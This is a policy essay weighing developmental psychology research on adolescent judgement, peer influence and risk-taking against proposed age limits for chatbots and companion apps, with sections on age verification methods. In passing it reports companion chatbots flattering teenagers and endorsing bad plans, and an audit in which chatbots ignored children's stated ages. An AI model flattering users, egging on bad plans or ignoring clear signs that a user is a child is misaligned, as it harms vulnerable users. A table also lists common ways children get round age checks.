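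Structural scans show that grey matter in the prefrontal cortex shrinks during adolescence. The brain prunes little-used connections and coats others with myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals. These changes continue into the twenties, hence the popular claim that the brain is not mature until 25. The claim is reasonable as a description of brain tissue, but Romer and colleagues show that the state of the tissue is weak evidence of how well people make decisions. Children with higher IQs tend to have a thinner cortex, but among adolescents the relationship reverses. One team found that adolescents with more mature white matter, the myelinated wiring, had taken more real-world risks. Another scanned 33 people three times each between childhood and young adulthood, and found no connection between the mismatch in their brains' development and the risks they reported taking. A sample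 that small could easily miss a modest connection, but the study tested the imbalance idea directly and did not support it.

Brain scans are even less informative about individuals. Satterthwaite and colleagues scanned a large group of people aged 8 to 22 during a memory task and found that differences due to age were much smaller than differences between individuals. A doctor could not tell from a teenager's scan whether they are ready for a companion app, because no pattern in it separates good decision-makers from bad ones.

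In 2012 the developmental scientists Eveline Crone and Ronald Dahl reviewed functional imaging studies of self-control and found that adolescents' control regions were more active than adults' in some tasks and less active in others. A scan may help to explain why 15-year-olds do worse than adults on a behavioural test of self-control, but it is not evidence of worse self-control if the test finds no difference. Lawmakers should therefore give most weight to the behavioural tests.

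### The maturity gap

According to UCI News, the news service of the University of California, Irvine, the American Psychological Association had described adolescents as competent to make sound decisions about health care, yet too short-sighted and impulsive to deserve the death penalty. These positions seemed to contradict each other, but Steinberg and colleagues argued in 2009 that both could be true, because reasoning matures by about 16 and self-control later. They based this on tests of more than 900 people aged 10 to 30.

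Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, repeated the test in eleven countries: China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. They recruited 5,404 city dwellers aged 10 to 30 and tested each one individually for two hours. To measure cognitive capacity, the ability to reason and weigh information when calm, they had participants repeat strings of digits backwards, do a working-memory task, and produce as many words as they could in a minute.

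The researchers measured psychosocial maturity, meaning self-control, resistance to social pressure and regard for the future, in four ways. Participants answered a questionnaire about standing up to friends, chose between smaller sums now and larger sums later, and played a card game in which they had to learn to avoid the decks that lost money in the long run. They also solved a puzzle while the researchers timed how long they thought before their first move, on the theory that impulsive people start at once.

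Cognitive capacity rose steeply from age 10 and changed little after 16. This plateau appeared in every country except Jordan, though scores in China, Colombia, India and Thailand rose again slightly towards 30. Psychosocial maturity rose in a straight line across the whole age range in the combined sample, but its pattern differed much more between countries. It levelled off in the twenties in the United States, declined after the mid-twenties in Colombia, and had no significant relationship with age in Jordan and Kenya.

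Icenogle and colleagues conclude that the law may reasonably use two age thresholds. They suggest 16 for decisions that people usually make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercive influence, and 18 or older for decisions where these are likely to affect judgement.

Their data fit the lower age better than the higher one. If a curve flattens at 16, a legislature can cite that as a reason to set the limit there. A straight line from 10 to 30 has no such point, and the year between 17 and 18 accounts for only a twentieth of the total gain. Age also explained only about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity, so most of the difference between people came from something else. The study compared people of different ages once, without following anyone over time, so a 28-year-old's greater patience could partly come from having a salary. It also measured "hot" thinking, the kind that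 emotion affects, in people sitting at a computer with a researcher nearby and no friends present. None of them were in a heated moment, though the measures may well identify people who would cope in one.

### When calm self-control matures

*A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) gives the most precise account of how the abilities used in calm conditions develop. Executive function means holding information in mind, planning, switching between tasks and stopping an automatic response. In one typical test, a light appears at the edge of a screen and the participant has to look the other way. The study combined four American datasets, which together covered 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 and 17 different tasks.

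The study fitted a flexible age curve to each of 23 measures, and 20 of them followed much the same course. Performance improved quickly between the ages of 10 and 15, with accuracy rising by about 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of the typical spread between people) a year. It improved a little between 15 and 18 and reached adult levels between 18 and 20. By 18, people had made more than 95% of the measurable improvement in accuracy and nearly all of the improvement in speed.

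The plateau at 16 and the plateau at 18 to 20 do not really conflict, since the late gains are small enough to look flat in a smaller sample. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function*, a study of Chinese adolescents, suggests that executive function still changes in the later teens. Stopping a response and switching tasks behaved as separate skills until about 15, then merged into one. The practical reading for lawmakers is that 13-year-olds are measurably behind adults on these tests, while 17-year-olds are barely behind.

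The results are harder to fit with the idea that self-control keeps growing through the twenties, because several of the tasks required people to stop themselves. Perhaps the ability to hold back matures earlier than the desire to, which would include patience, independence from friends and a lower appetite for excitement. These are partly matters of taste and circumstance, and a government needs a better reason to override people's tastes than to make up for an ability they lack.

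### Risk-taking in the laboratory

In 2015 a team led by the developmental psychologist Ivy Defoe published the first meta-analysis to pool experiments that gave children, adolescents and adults the same choices. If teenagers were natural risk-takers, they should take more risks than both other groups. Adolescents took more risks than adults, by 0.37 of a standard deviation, but the same amount as children. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a randomly chosen adolescent would take more risk than a randomly chosen adult about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adolescents aged 11 to 13 took slightly more risks than older adolescents.

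The detailed results only partly support the dual-systems account. As it predicts, adolescents took more risks than adults on "hot" tasks, where players see at once whether they have won or lost. But when a task offered a safe option, adolescents took fewer risks than children, which the account does not predict. *Heightened adolescent risk taking*, a review that builds on the meta-analysis, attributes the difference between laboratory results and real-world behaviour partly to opportunity. A ten-year-old may be as inclined to take risks as a 16-year-old but is more closely supervised and cannot drive.

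Rosenbaum, Venkatraman and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Do adolescents always take more risks than adults?* that individual experiments disagree a good deal. In *Adolescents’ heightened risk-seeking in a probabilistic gambling task*, risky choices peaked at 14.38 years. A 2025 study of 114 people aged 12 to 23, *Social and non-social risk-taking in adolescence*, found no relationship between age and risk-taking, neither a steady rise nor a peak in the middle of the age range. When the researchers split the sample in two, however, the 18- to 23-year-olds took more risks than the younger group. The games used in such experiments also may not reflect everyday risk-taking. Participants in *Valence biases in reinforcement learning shift across adolescence and modulate subsequent memory* reported the most risk-taking in their own lives at about 15, but those reports did not correlate significantly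 with how they played.

A team led by Natasha Duell studied risk-taking in the eleven-country sample, using a driving game, a game of inflating a balloon without bursting it, and questions about drinking, fighting and similar behaviour. Risk-taking rose and then fell with age, and was generally highest in late adolescence. Results were more consistent across countries for the games than for the questions, as one would expect if teenagers everywhere are inclined to take risks but have different opportunities to do so.

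A 13-year-old with a phone can open a companion app as easily as a 19-year-old can, without the practical obstacles that keep younger adolescents from driving or getting into bars. Laboratory studies, which give all participants the same access to risk, may therefore be a better guide to chatbot use than real-world patterns of risk-taking. They give a little support to worrying more about 12-year-olds than about 17-year-olds.

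### Friends in the room

The dual-systems account predicts that teenagers will take more risks when friends are present. Gardner and Steinberg tested this in *Peer influence on risk taking, risk preference, and risky decision making* (2005). They randomly assigned 306 people, in groups aged 13 to 16, 18 to 22, and 24 and over, to complete a risk-taking task and two questionnaires either alone or with two others of their own age. Participants took more risks with peers present, and the effect was stronger in the two younger groups than in those aged 24 and over. Supporters of an age limit of 18 tend to leave out the result for 18- to 22-year-olds.

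Chein and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind peer influence in *Peers increase adolescent risk taking by enhancing activity in the brain's reward* (2011). Adolescents, young adults and older adults played a driving game in a scanner, once alone and once while friends watched from the next room. Only the adolescents had more activity in reward-related regions when friends were watching. This experiment comes closest to linking brain activity to the behaviour, but activity in a reward region does not prove that the person enjoyed anything, because the same regions respond to other events.

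Later experiments have made the effect look smaller and more conditional. Defoe, Dubas and colleagues (2019), in *Is the Peer Presence Effect … only Present in Males?*, gave the same driving game to 327 Dutch pupils aged 12 to 16. When a traffic light turns yellow at a junction, players can brake and lose three seconds, or drive on and lose six seconds if they crash and none if they don't. The school's fastest player would win a prize. Pupils took no more risks overall with two classmates than alone. Boys took more risks than girls when classmates were there, but not when they played alone. Several schools ran short of time, so only 79 of the 120 pupils in the group condition finished the game, which weakens the result. Riskier players reported more dangerous behaviour in traffic, more drinking and more delinquency, which is some evidence that the game measures risk-taking in real life.

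*Explore with Me* found that being watched by peers made adolescents take fewer risks and explore more. *Effects of peer observation on risky decision-making in adolescence* (2022), a meta-analysis of 53 reports with over 5,000 participants, found that being watched increased risk-taking by a small amount, 0.16 standard deviations. The effect was significant only where the peers also expressed a liking for risk. The broader *A meta-analysis of susceptibility to peer influence effects in adolescence* (2025), which covered generous and antisocial behaviour as well as risk-taking, found an effect of 0.47 across 79 reports. Adolescents responded more to seeing what their peers did than to their peers' presence.

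Friends' words and actions seem to affect adolescents' risk-taking more than their presence alone. In *Driving Under the Influence of Risky Peers*, adolescents crashed a simulated car much more often when their passengers liked risk and told them how to drive. Adults, however, can reduce risk-taking. The review *The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* reports that peers' effect on risk-taking disappeared in experiments that added a slightly older adult to the group, and that teenagers also took fewer risks when their mother or an unfamiliar adult was present.

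Two experiments are closer to chatbot use because the influence came through a screen. In *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, 563 people rated how dangerous everyday situations were, saw ratings supposedly given by a group of teenagers or adults, and rated the situations again. People of every age moved towards the ratings they had seen, and younger people moved further. In *Adolescent and adult risk-taking in virtual social contexts*, just over 60 people made gambles while fictitious peers on the screen watched or gave advice. On the riskiest gambles, adolescents and adults made similar choices in private. Adolescents gambled more than adults when they thought someone was watching and when the advice was to play safe, but adults gambled more when the advice was to take the risk. Teenagers may therefore be more easily influenced than adults when judging danger but less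 likely to follow advice about what to do, although one small experiment is weak evidence for the second point.

### Exploration and inexperience

Romer and colleagues accept that adolescence is risky for some people. They object to describing the whole age group as having a strong drive and weak control, because this treats three kinds of risk-taking as one.

Impulsive risk-taking, in which people act without thinking and barely notice the risk, peaks in adolescence, but mainly in a minority who were already impulsive as children and often remain so as adults. Taking known risks, where people can see the odds and the stakes, declines steadily from childhood. Adolescents are more tolerant than adults of ambiguous risks, where the odds are unknown, and sometimes choose better as a result. In one experiment, adults disliked unknown odds so much that they gave up options with a higher average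 payoff, while adolescents were willing to try them.

People learn about unknown things by trying them. Romer and colleagues connect this exploration to sensation seeking, the appetite for new and exciting experiences, which peaked at about 16 in girls and 19 in boys in an American survey of 1,800 young people. Sensation seekers tend to have better working memory than other adolescents, which does not fit well with the view that they lack control. In a study that followed young people in Philadelphia, sensation seekers aged 13 to 15 tried drugs but did not usually go on to regular use. Those whose use increased were much more likely to be impulsive.

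The ages at which people come to harm also seem not to fit the imbalance model. If the imbalance were the cause, harm should be greatest in the middle teens, when the gap between drive and control is widest. In the United States, smoking and cannabis use peak at around 20, gonorrhoea and chlamydia between 20 and 24, and the share of driving deaths due to alcohol between 21 and 34. By then self-control has matured, but people are still new to driving, drinking and sex. Romer and colleagues infer that inexperience causes much of the harm. Defenders of the dual-systems account can answer that 15-year-olds come to less harm only because adults keep them away from cars and alcohol. The figures fit both explanations, and Romer and colleagues agree that growing opportunity plays a part.

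The critics also argue that teenagers respond to information. Between 1975 and the 2010s, American adolescents drank less in years when more of them thought drinking dangerous, and the same was true of smoking (correlations of −0.83 and −0.80). Yearly averages can move together for other reasons, such as the price of cigarettes, but the relationship would probably be weaker if teenagers ignored warnings. Steinberg's account gives more support to keeping temptations away from teenagers, while the critics' account gives more support to warnings and practice.

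Crone and Dahl see adolescence as a period when social and emotional learning becomes unusually flexible. Around puberty, people become more interested in what others think of them and more willing to change their goals as their social world changes. These changes make them vulnerable to bad company but also help them learn to live among people outside their family. *Towards a New Dynamic Interaction Model of Adolescent CUD Manifestation*, a review about cannabis, groups their model with Romer's because risk-taking is partly useful in both.

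On this view, a companion app could do harm even if it poses no obvious danger. If adolescents are specially equipped to learn from how people react to them, months of practice with a partner that never takes offence could teach them the wrong lesson, precisely because they learn well. Exploration theorists therefore have reason to care what the product teaches, but no general reason to favour open access.

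### From averages to legal ages

Icenogle and colleagues write that developmental science should "inform, but not dictate" where the law puts its age boundaries. The warning is needed because the findings reach legislators in simplified form. For example, *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* uses the imbalance model and the maturity gap together to explain why young people take risks, but omits the objections that Romer and colleagues had raised.

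A criminal court that treats a mature 16-year-old as immature does him little harm, since it punishes him less than he may deserve. A law that uses the same evidence to exclude his age group from a service denies him access despite his maturity. How much overlap in maturity between age groups is acceptable when setting a fixed age limit is a legal question as much as a psychological one. An age limit also delays access for the minority who are impulsive at every age, but on Romer and colleagues' account many of them will be no less impulsive when they reach it.

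### Is talking to a chatbot hot or cold?

None of these experiments put a teenager in conversation with a chatbot. Anyone who applies them to chatbots has to decide what kind of situation a conversation is. One way is to check for Icenogle and colleagues' three conditions: time pressure, emotional arousal and coercive influence.

When Bridget asks an assistant to check an equation, she is in a cold situation because she is alone and calm, she can reread the reply, and the assistant gains nothing by persuading her of a particular answer. According to the eleven-country data, she will reason about as well as an adult at 16 and nearly as well at 15. Younger adolescents are further behind, but checking an equation with a chatbot requires little mature judgement and the stakes are low. Her question about contraception has higher stakes and involves some embarrassment, but she can take her time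 over it, and it resembles the health-care decisions for which psychologists have long considered adolescents competent.

Homework still tempts students to take the answer now instead of learning the method for later, which is the same choice as taking a smaller sum today over a larger one next month. The Turkish mathematics trial suggests that many students take the answer. But Romer and colleagues report that this kind of impatience falls quickly between childhood and early adolescence and very little afterwards, so it gives no special reason to restrict 15-year-olds rather than students in general.

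Suppose Bridget is up at one in the morning, tired and upset about her friends, talking to a chatbot character that says it understands her better than they do. Neugnot-Cerioli (2026), in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI*, argues that such exchanges reach adolescents where they are most vulnerable, because they reason well in neutral settings but less well when social feedback, emotion or immediate reward is involved. A companion chatbot supplies all three, and it gives approval without the disagreements and embarrassments that teach teenagers about other people. The peer experiments support this argument, because a companion influences adolescents most by actively encouraging them, and chatbots do this when they agree with bad plans.

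The comparison has weaknesses, however. Teenagers in the peer experiments were performing for people whose opinion would still matter at school the next day, and a chatbot has no standing there. Bridget also has no prize to race for and can wait an hour before replying. A chatbot might even affect her more like the adult whose presence made the peer effect disappear. Whether it resembles a peer or that adult probably depends on how its maker designed it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one chatbot wrote like a best friend and the other more like a sensible adult.

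Neugnot-Cerioli drew on consultations with experts and companies, a two-day workshop and a policy meeting in Paris. These are good sources of ideas about what might go wrong, but they do not test those ideas. She calls the imbalance between reward and control well established, but Romer and colleagues dispute this. Her most useful observation may be that the type of product does not determine whether an exchange is hot or cold, since a general assistant can also serve as a companion. She cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said chatting with a chatbot felt like talking to a friend, as did half of those with special educational needs or a health condition.

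The table sets out how far each finding has to travel to reach a chatbot.

| Finding | Where it comes from | What must also be true for chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Calm reasoning reaches adult levels between about 16 and 20 (Icenogle and colleagues; Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues) | Tests of memory, planning and attention | Judging a chatbot's answer takes the same abilities |
| Adolescents take more risks than adults when results are immediate (the 2015 meta-analysis) | Gambling and card games | A warm reply works on a teenager like a win |
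| Friends who encourage risk increase it (*Driving Under the Influence of Risky Peers*) | Simulated driving | A teenager takes encouragement from software as from a friend |
| Younger people adjust their view of danger more (*Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*) | Ratings of everyday situations, with other people's answers shown | A chatbot's opinion counts for as much as a group of people's |

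The last of these requires the least extrapolation, since in both situations someone reads another opinion on a screen. Driving games require the most. A driver at a yellow light makes a choice in two to four seconds and learns the result at once. Any effect a companion app has on Owen develops over months, through attachment and habit, and he gets no signal as clear as a crash that he has gone wrong. Research on split-second risk provides some evidence about whether he will act on a reckless suggestion tonight, but very little about whether four months of simulated romance is bad for him.

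The distinction between hot and cold decisions also applies to the use of a single app. Owen can decide calmly on a Sunday afternoon whether he wants a companion and until what hour, and the evidence suggests he does this about as well as an adult. At one in the morning he may ignore the limit he set. That favours rules that hold people to what they chose when calm, such as a cut-off that nobody can lift in the middle of the night.

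If late-night intimacy with a chatbot is emotionally arousing, the psychological evidence gives no reason to expect that Owen will handle it well on his 18th birthday. Icenogle and colleagues say that even young adults may decide immaturely in arousing situations, and Gardner and Steinberg found that peers also influence 18- to 22-year-olds. A legislature that relied on this research alone would either set the limit in the twenties or ask companies to make these conversations less arousing for everyone. Choosing 18 requires a further reason, such as the convention that adults may take their own risks.

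A fairly cheap experiment could answer part of the question. Researchers could recruit people aged 13 to 25, upset half of them by having them recall a recent quarrel, and randomly assign each participant a chatbot that writes like either a friend or a helper. The chatbot would endorse a mildly bad plan, and the researchers would record who went along with it. If the friendly chatbot swayed upset 14-year-olds much more than upset 24-year-olds, that would be direct evidence for an age limit. If it swayed both groups equally, the case for regulating the chatbot's design instead would be stronger.

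## Age as a stand-in for capacity

Legislators use age limits instead of testing each adolescent's judgement, although the eleven-country study showed that people of the same age differ a great deal in maturity. An age limit therefore shuts out some people who would cope and lets in some who won't. Applying the limit online leads to further mistakes, because companies first have to find out how old their users are.

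### Why rules use age

Age is easier and cheaper to check than judgement. Most countries register births, and most people own a document that proves their age. A test of judgement would need examiners, and somebody would have to decide what counted as a pass. Governments do pay for examiners when enough is at stake, as with driving, but a driving examiner can see most of what matters in forty minutes beside the learner. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a 15-year-old will keep a sense of proportion about a simulated boyfriend.

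An age limit is also predictable. A 14-year-old knows the day she may join a service, her parents can prepare for it, and the company knows whom to refuse.

Perhaps the best reason to use age instead of testing capacity is that officials find age hard to abuse. In the American South, registrars used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, choosing who had to take them and marking the answers as they pleased, until Congress began to abolish the tests in 1965. Officials have much less discretion over a date of birth. A maturity test for chatbots would be less sinister, but it would probably favour confident, well-spoken teenagers, especially those whose parents paid for coaching. It would also be more hurtful than an age limit, because a 15-year-old who failed would learn that an examiner thought her less mature than her friends.

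### Judging a person by her age group

Suppose Bridget, at 15, has better judgement than most adults. A minimum age of 16 would still bar her from conversational AI because of what other 15-year-olds are like. People object to this reasoning in other settings. A warehouse that refused to interview women because women lift less on average would wrong a strong woman who applied.

Defenders of age limits reply that everyone passes through every age. The woman the warehouse turns away will still be a woman next year, but Bridget will be 16. Over a lifetime, an age limit restricts everyone for the same years. The US Supreme Court relied partly on this idea in 1976, in *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia*. Massachusetts made its state police officers retire at 50, and Robert Murgia had to go four months after passing a medical examination. Nobody disputed that he was fit for the job. The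 court upheld the rule, observing that everyone who lives a normal span reaches old age.

The reply works best for a rule that has long been in force. A new ban takes from today's 15-year-olds something that people a year or two older had at the same age. This unfairness is temporary, and a government could soften it by letting existing users keep their access.

A more serious weakness is that the same wait harms some people far more than others. Imagine Ruth, also 15, who has a muscle condition that keeps her off school for weeks at a time. She dictates her essays to an assistant because typing tires her, and it takes her through the lessons she has missed. In the afternoons, while her friends are in class, she talks to a companion app. A ban on all chatbots would inconvenience Bridget, but Ruth would lose a good part of a year's schooling and company, which she would not get back when the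 wait ended.

Ruth is invented, but the surveys of isolated young people and of children with health conditions suggest that adolescents like her are not rare.

Supporters of a ban can answer that isolated adolescents are also the most likely to be harmed by a companion app. If so, those who lose most from the ban also gain most from it, and it is not obviously unfair to them. This answer is reasonable for companion apps, though nobody has shown that they make lonely adolescents lonelier, but it does not apply to an assistant that takes dictation. A government could exempt disabled pupils, perhaps by letting schools and clinics provide access, but somebody would have to decide who qualified, and Ruth would have to disclose her condition to recover what she already had. A law that did not cover general-purpose assistants would avoid this problem.

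### Voting, medical consent and alcohol

Most countries let people vote at 18, though Austrians can vote at 16, as can Scots in elections to their own parliament. Adults do not have to show that they understand the issues. One foolish vote among millions does almost no damage, and a well-informed 17-year-old who has to wait loses little influence, so a country can choose 16 or 18 without doing much harm. The debate over the voting age is largely about who counts as a full member of the community.

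English law on medical treatment uses age as a presumption about capacity. Under the Family Law Reform Act 1969, people of 16 and 17 can consent to treatment as adults do, and a younger patient can consent if she understands the treatment well enough to pass the Gillick test. This corrects many of the mistakes that would result from a bare age limit.

Alcohol limits have much less to do with capacity. British shops may sell alcohol to 18-year-olds, while Americans have to wait until 21 because Congress threatened in 1984 to withhold highway money from states with a lower limit. Few people doubt that a 20-year-old American, who can vote and join the army, understands the effects of alcohol. The limit is meant to prevent deaths, and fatal crashes among young drivers fell in states that raised it. Exempting sensible 20-year-olds would not help much, because several drinks may impair their judgment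 too.

Of the three, alcohol is the closest comparison for late-night intimacy with a companion app, because Owen's judgment may also be impaired by one in the morning. But a legislator who relied on the comparison would need data like the crash statistics, and no such data exist for companion apps.

### What different age limits get wrong

The figures in this example are invented, because nobody has measured how many adolescents could use a companion app sensibly, and people would disagree about what counts as sensible. Suppose that 30% of 13-year-olds have the capacity to use one sensibly, along with 45% of 14-year-olds, 60% of 15-year-olds, 75% of 16-year-olds and 85% of 17-year-olds. In a group with 1,000 people of each age, 2,950 would have that capacity and 2,050 would not.

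Let *c* stand for the harm of shutting out one person who would have coped, and *h* for the harm of letting in one person who won't. The table shows the mistakes each age limit causes, and how large *h* has to be for that limit to do the least total harm.

| Minimum age | People shut out who would cope | People let in who won't | Best limit when *h* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (everyone in the example gets in) | 0 | 2,050 | below 0.43*c* |
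| 14 | 300 | 1,350 | 0.43*c* to 0.82*c* |
| 15 | 750 | 800 | 0.82*c* to 1.5*c* |
| 16 | 1,350 | 400 | 1.5*c* to 3*c* |
| 17 | 2,100 | 150 | 3*c* to 5.7*c* |
| 18 | 2,950 | 0 | above 5.7*c* |

Legislators usually propose an age limit of 16 or 18. The total harm is 2,950*c* with a limit of 18 and 1,350*c* + 400*h* with a limit of 16. Raising the limit from 16 to 18 avoids 400*h* of harm but adds 1,600*c*, so it is worthwhile only if letting in one person who can't cope is more than four times as bad as shutting out one who can (*h* > 4*c*). Admitting everyone from 13 does 2,050*h* of harm. Compared with that, a limit of 16 avoids 1,650*h* and adds 1,350*c*, so it is better if *h* exceeds about 0.82*c*.

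Raising the age limit from 17 to 18 excludes only the 17-year-olds. This causes a loss of 850*c* and avoids a loss of 150*h*, so it is worthwhile only if *h* is above 5.7*c*. If *h* is 5*c*, a limit of 18 is better than 16, but 17 is better than either.

*h* is an average over everyone wrongly let in, most of whom will come to little harm, so the deaths of some adolescents do not by themselves show that it is enormous. If 99 in every 100 come to no harm, the harm to the other one must be more than 400 times as bad as one wrongful exclusion for *h* to exceed 4*c*. That is easy to believe if the harm is a suicide, but hard to believe if it is a few weeks of lost sleep.

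The values of *c* and *h* also depend on the product. For an assistant that helps with algebra, *c* is high, *h* is low, and more 13-year-olds would cope with it. For a companion app, the reverse may be true. The same method can therefore support a limit of 13 for the algebra assistant and 17 for the companion app.

The example simplifies a good deal. It assumes that access does equal harm to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old who can't cope with it, although the younger one may be in more danger, which would strengthen the case for a low limit and weaken the case for 18. It ignores what immature adolescents lose when a rule rightly keeps them out, such as help with homework. It also considers only full access or none, when a middle tier would make both kinds of mistake less harmful.

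### Finding out how old someone is

The calculations above assume that everyone's age is known. In an off-licence, the shop assistant looks at the customer, asks for ID if in doubt, and keeps no copy. A chatbot company cannot see its users, so it has to use some form of age assurance, meaning any method of finding out a user's age.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, judges age-assurance methods on their technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) names seven that can work well enough to show that a user is at least 18. Britain's social media ban also needs methods that work at 16, which Ofcom assessed in its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (October 2026). *UK social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four of the seven also qualified at 16: photo ID matching, bank checks, digital ID services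 and facial age estimation. The other three prove only that someone is an adult. Ofcom rejected self-declaration and parental consent as ineffective.

| Method | How it works | Accuracy | Privacy cost | How a child might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The user types a birth date | Depends entirely on honesty | Very low | Type a different date |
| Photo ID matching | Software compares a passport or licence with a live image of the user | High, for people who have ID | High, since a company handles both a document and a face | Use a forged document, or have an older person do the check |
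| Bank check | With the user's consent, the bank passes on the age it has on record | High, for people with an account | Moderate, since it connects a bank record to an online account | Use a relative's bank account |
| Digital ID service | A provider verifies the user once and then confirms their age to other services | As good as the original check | Moderate, since the provider may learn which services a person uses | Borrow a phone that someone older has verified |
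| Facial age estimation | Software guesses age from a live image | Errors of several years around 16 | Moderate, since it needs a face but no name | Wear make-up, or show an older face |
| Credit card, mobile network or email check | The service looks for signs that the user is an adult | Cannot show that someone is 16 | Moderate | Use a parent's card, phone or email address |
| Inference from behaviour | A model guesses age from what the user does on the service | Varies, and needs time to work | High if the model reads private conversations | Use an adult's account |

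Facial age estimation is weakest for people near the legal age limit, although it seems the least troublesome method because it needs no documents. Love Ballymena's *UK social media ban* (2026) describes Ofcom's remedy, which copies the "Challenge 25" rule in British shops. A company sets the pass mark well above the legal minimum and sends everyone who looks younger to a second check. If it allowed for errors of three years, anyone who looked under 19 would need further proof of being 16. Most 16- and 17-year-olds would fall into that group, so the scan would mainly spare older adults from having to show documents.

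The second check usually requires photo ID, and Stanciuc notes that all four approved methods depend on it in some form. According to Love Ballymena, around 150,000 British 16- and 17-year-olds, roughly a tenth of the age group, have neither a passport nor a driving licence. About 90% of the age group have a bank account, so some of those without ID could use a bank check instead. The rest would have to obtain a document. Documents cost money, so poorer teenagers are probably over-represented among those without one. For some of them, an age limit of 16 could in practice become a limit of 18.

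Adults have to prove their age too, because a company can't tell who is under 16 without checking everyone else. Some won't need a new check, since a service may already hold reliable evidence that an account belongs to an adult. Others will object to giving a face scan or bank details to a contractor they have never heard of. *Ofcom sets out "highly effective" UK age checks for Under 16s* (Jackson, 2026) cites an earlier breach at Discord, a messaging service, that involved British users' government ID. A leak from a chatbot company could be worse if it connected someone's passport to months of conversations about their marriage or sexuality. A reusable age token is one way to reduce this danger. The user proves their age once, on their own device, which then sends each service only a statement such as "over 18".

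Wrong decisions also need correcting. Ofcom studied 32 pornography, social media and dating services and found that some gave users no way to appeal. At some, a person who failed a check could only try the same method again. Only six could supply figures on how many appeals had succeeded.

### Small errors among many users

An age check that is right most of the time can still misjudge many people. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has a million users, 10% of them minors, and that its age check catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The check would miss 10,000 minors and wrongly flag 45,000 adults.

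Of 100,000 minors, the check catches 90,000 and misses 10,000. Of 900,000 adults, it wrongly flags 45,000. A third of the 135,000 people it flags are adults.

The share of flagged users who are adults depends heavily on who uses the service. If only 2% of the million were minors, as might be true of an assistant used mainly at work, the same check would flag 18,000 minors and 49,000 adults, so nearly three-quarters of those flagged would be adults. A stricter check would catch more minors but also flag more adults. If it caught 98% of minors on the original service and flagged 15% of adults, it would miss only 2,000 minors, but it would flag 135,000 adults, more than the 98,000 minors it caught.

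The harm done by a mistaken age check depends on what happens to the person it flags. An adult who has to show a driving licence loses a few minutes and some privacy, while one without ID may lose access to the service. If the company merely switches the user to a version for teenagers, a mistake does less harm, so the company can reasonably flag people more readily.

An imperfect check changes the earlier comparison between an age limit and open access only a little. Suppose that 10% of under-16s get past the limit of 16, whether or not they would cope, and that the check wrongly turns away 5% of 16- and 17-year-olds. The number wrongly shut out falls from 1,350 to 1,295, because some capable 14- and 15-year-olds slip through, while the number wrongly let in rises from 400 to 545. The limit still beats open access if *h* exceeds about 0.86*c*, compared with 0.82*c* before. Leaks make an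 age limit both less useful and less burdensome, so on their own they are a poor argument against having one. The stronger objection is the burden that the checks place on every adult who has to take one.

### Whether chatbots can tell a child's age

Users tell chatbots about themselves, which gives chatbot companies information that a shop lacks. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested whether five popular chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity) could work out that a user was a child, and whether they then acted on it. At the time, four of the five companies' policies barred children under 13, while Google's allowed them to use Gemini with a parent's consent.

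The researchers wrote messages from imaginary children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, and from an imaginary teenager and adult. Some messages revealed the child's age outright, such as "I am in the 4th grade", while others only hinted at it by mentioning a television programme or a piece of homework. The researchers misspelled the younger children's messages to suit their age. A program typed the messages into each chatbot's website without logging in, then asked the chatbot to guess the user's age as a number. Every session ended with a request for a short poem about dogs, to see whether the chatbot had blocked the user. The team ran 1,050 sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

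When the message stated the child's age, the chatbots correctly guessed that the user was under 13 in 93% of single-message tests and 99% of longer conversations. From hints alone, they guessed correctly 19% of the time after one hint and 42% after six. The 11-year-old was the hardest to identify, with one correct guess in 15 even after all six hints. Like the face scans, the chatbots did worst with children near the age limit.

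None of the chatbots blocked a child in any of the 720 sessions with child users. Twice a chatbot suggested involving a trusted adult, but it did not mention parental consent. The researchers call the chatbots' behavior "willful ignorance" because some replies used childish language while insisting that the user was older. In one session, ChatGPT accepted a birthday that made the user 5, then changed its estimate to 16 in the next reply.

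The phrase attributes a motive to software, and some of the results have simpler explanations. Most users of these services are older than 12, so guesses based on little evidence will tend to be too high. That does not excuse the failure to act when users plainly stated their age, which resulted from how the services were designed. The researchers showed this by instructing a Gemini model to keep an estimate of the user's age and end the chat once it was confident that the user was under 13. It ended the chat with 59 of 60 imaginary children who gave their age in a single message. When given only a single hint, it ended 6 of 72 chats, all with the imaginary 5-year-old.

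The audit used scripted children, and real children write less tidily. It did not test whether chatbots could tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, as a limit of 16 would require. The program never logged in, so the audit could not examine any checks that companies run on accounts. Real children would also soon learn not to mention being 11, so this kind of check would mainly catch those who were not trying to hide their age.

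OpenAI runs such a check on accounts. It announced in September 2025 that ChatGPT would predict whether a user was under 18 and give the teenage version to anyone whose age was in doubt. Adults it misjudged could prove their age. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* points out that neither OpenAI nor Character.AI, which also estimates ages, has disclosed much about how its system works or whether it looks for children under 13. Outsiders therefore can't work out the two percentages in the million-user example for ChatGPT. OpenAI's approach to doubtful cases at least leads to the less harmful mistake, since a misjudged adult loses only some functions for a while.

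Ofcom found that inferring age from behaviour on social media varied in performance and may have missed large numbers of children. Its *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026), a summary of its findings, adds that a company can infer a child's age only after the child has signed up and used the service for a while. Inference therefore can't enforce a ban at sign-up. It is better suited to deciding which version of a service an existing user should have.

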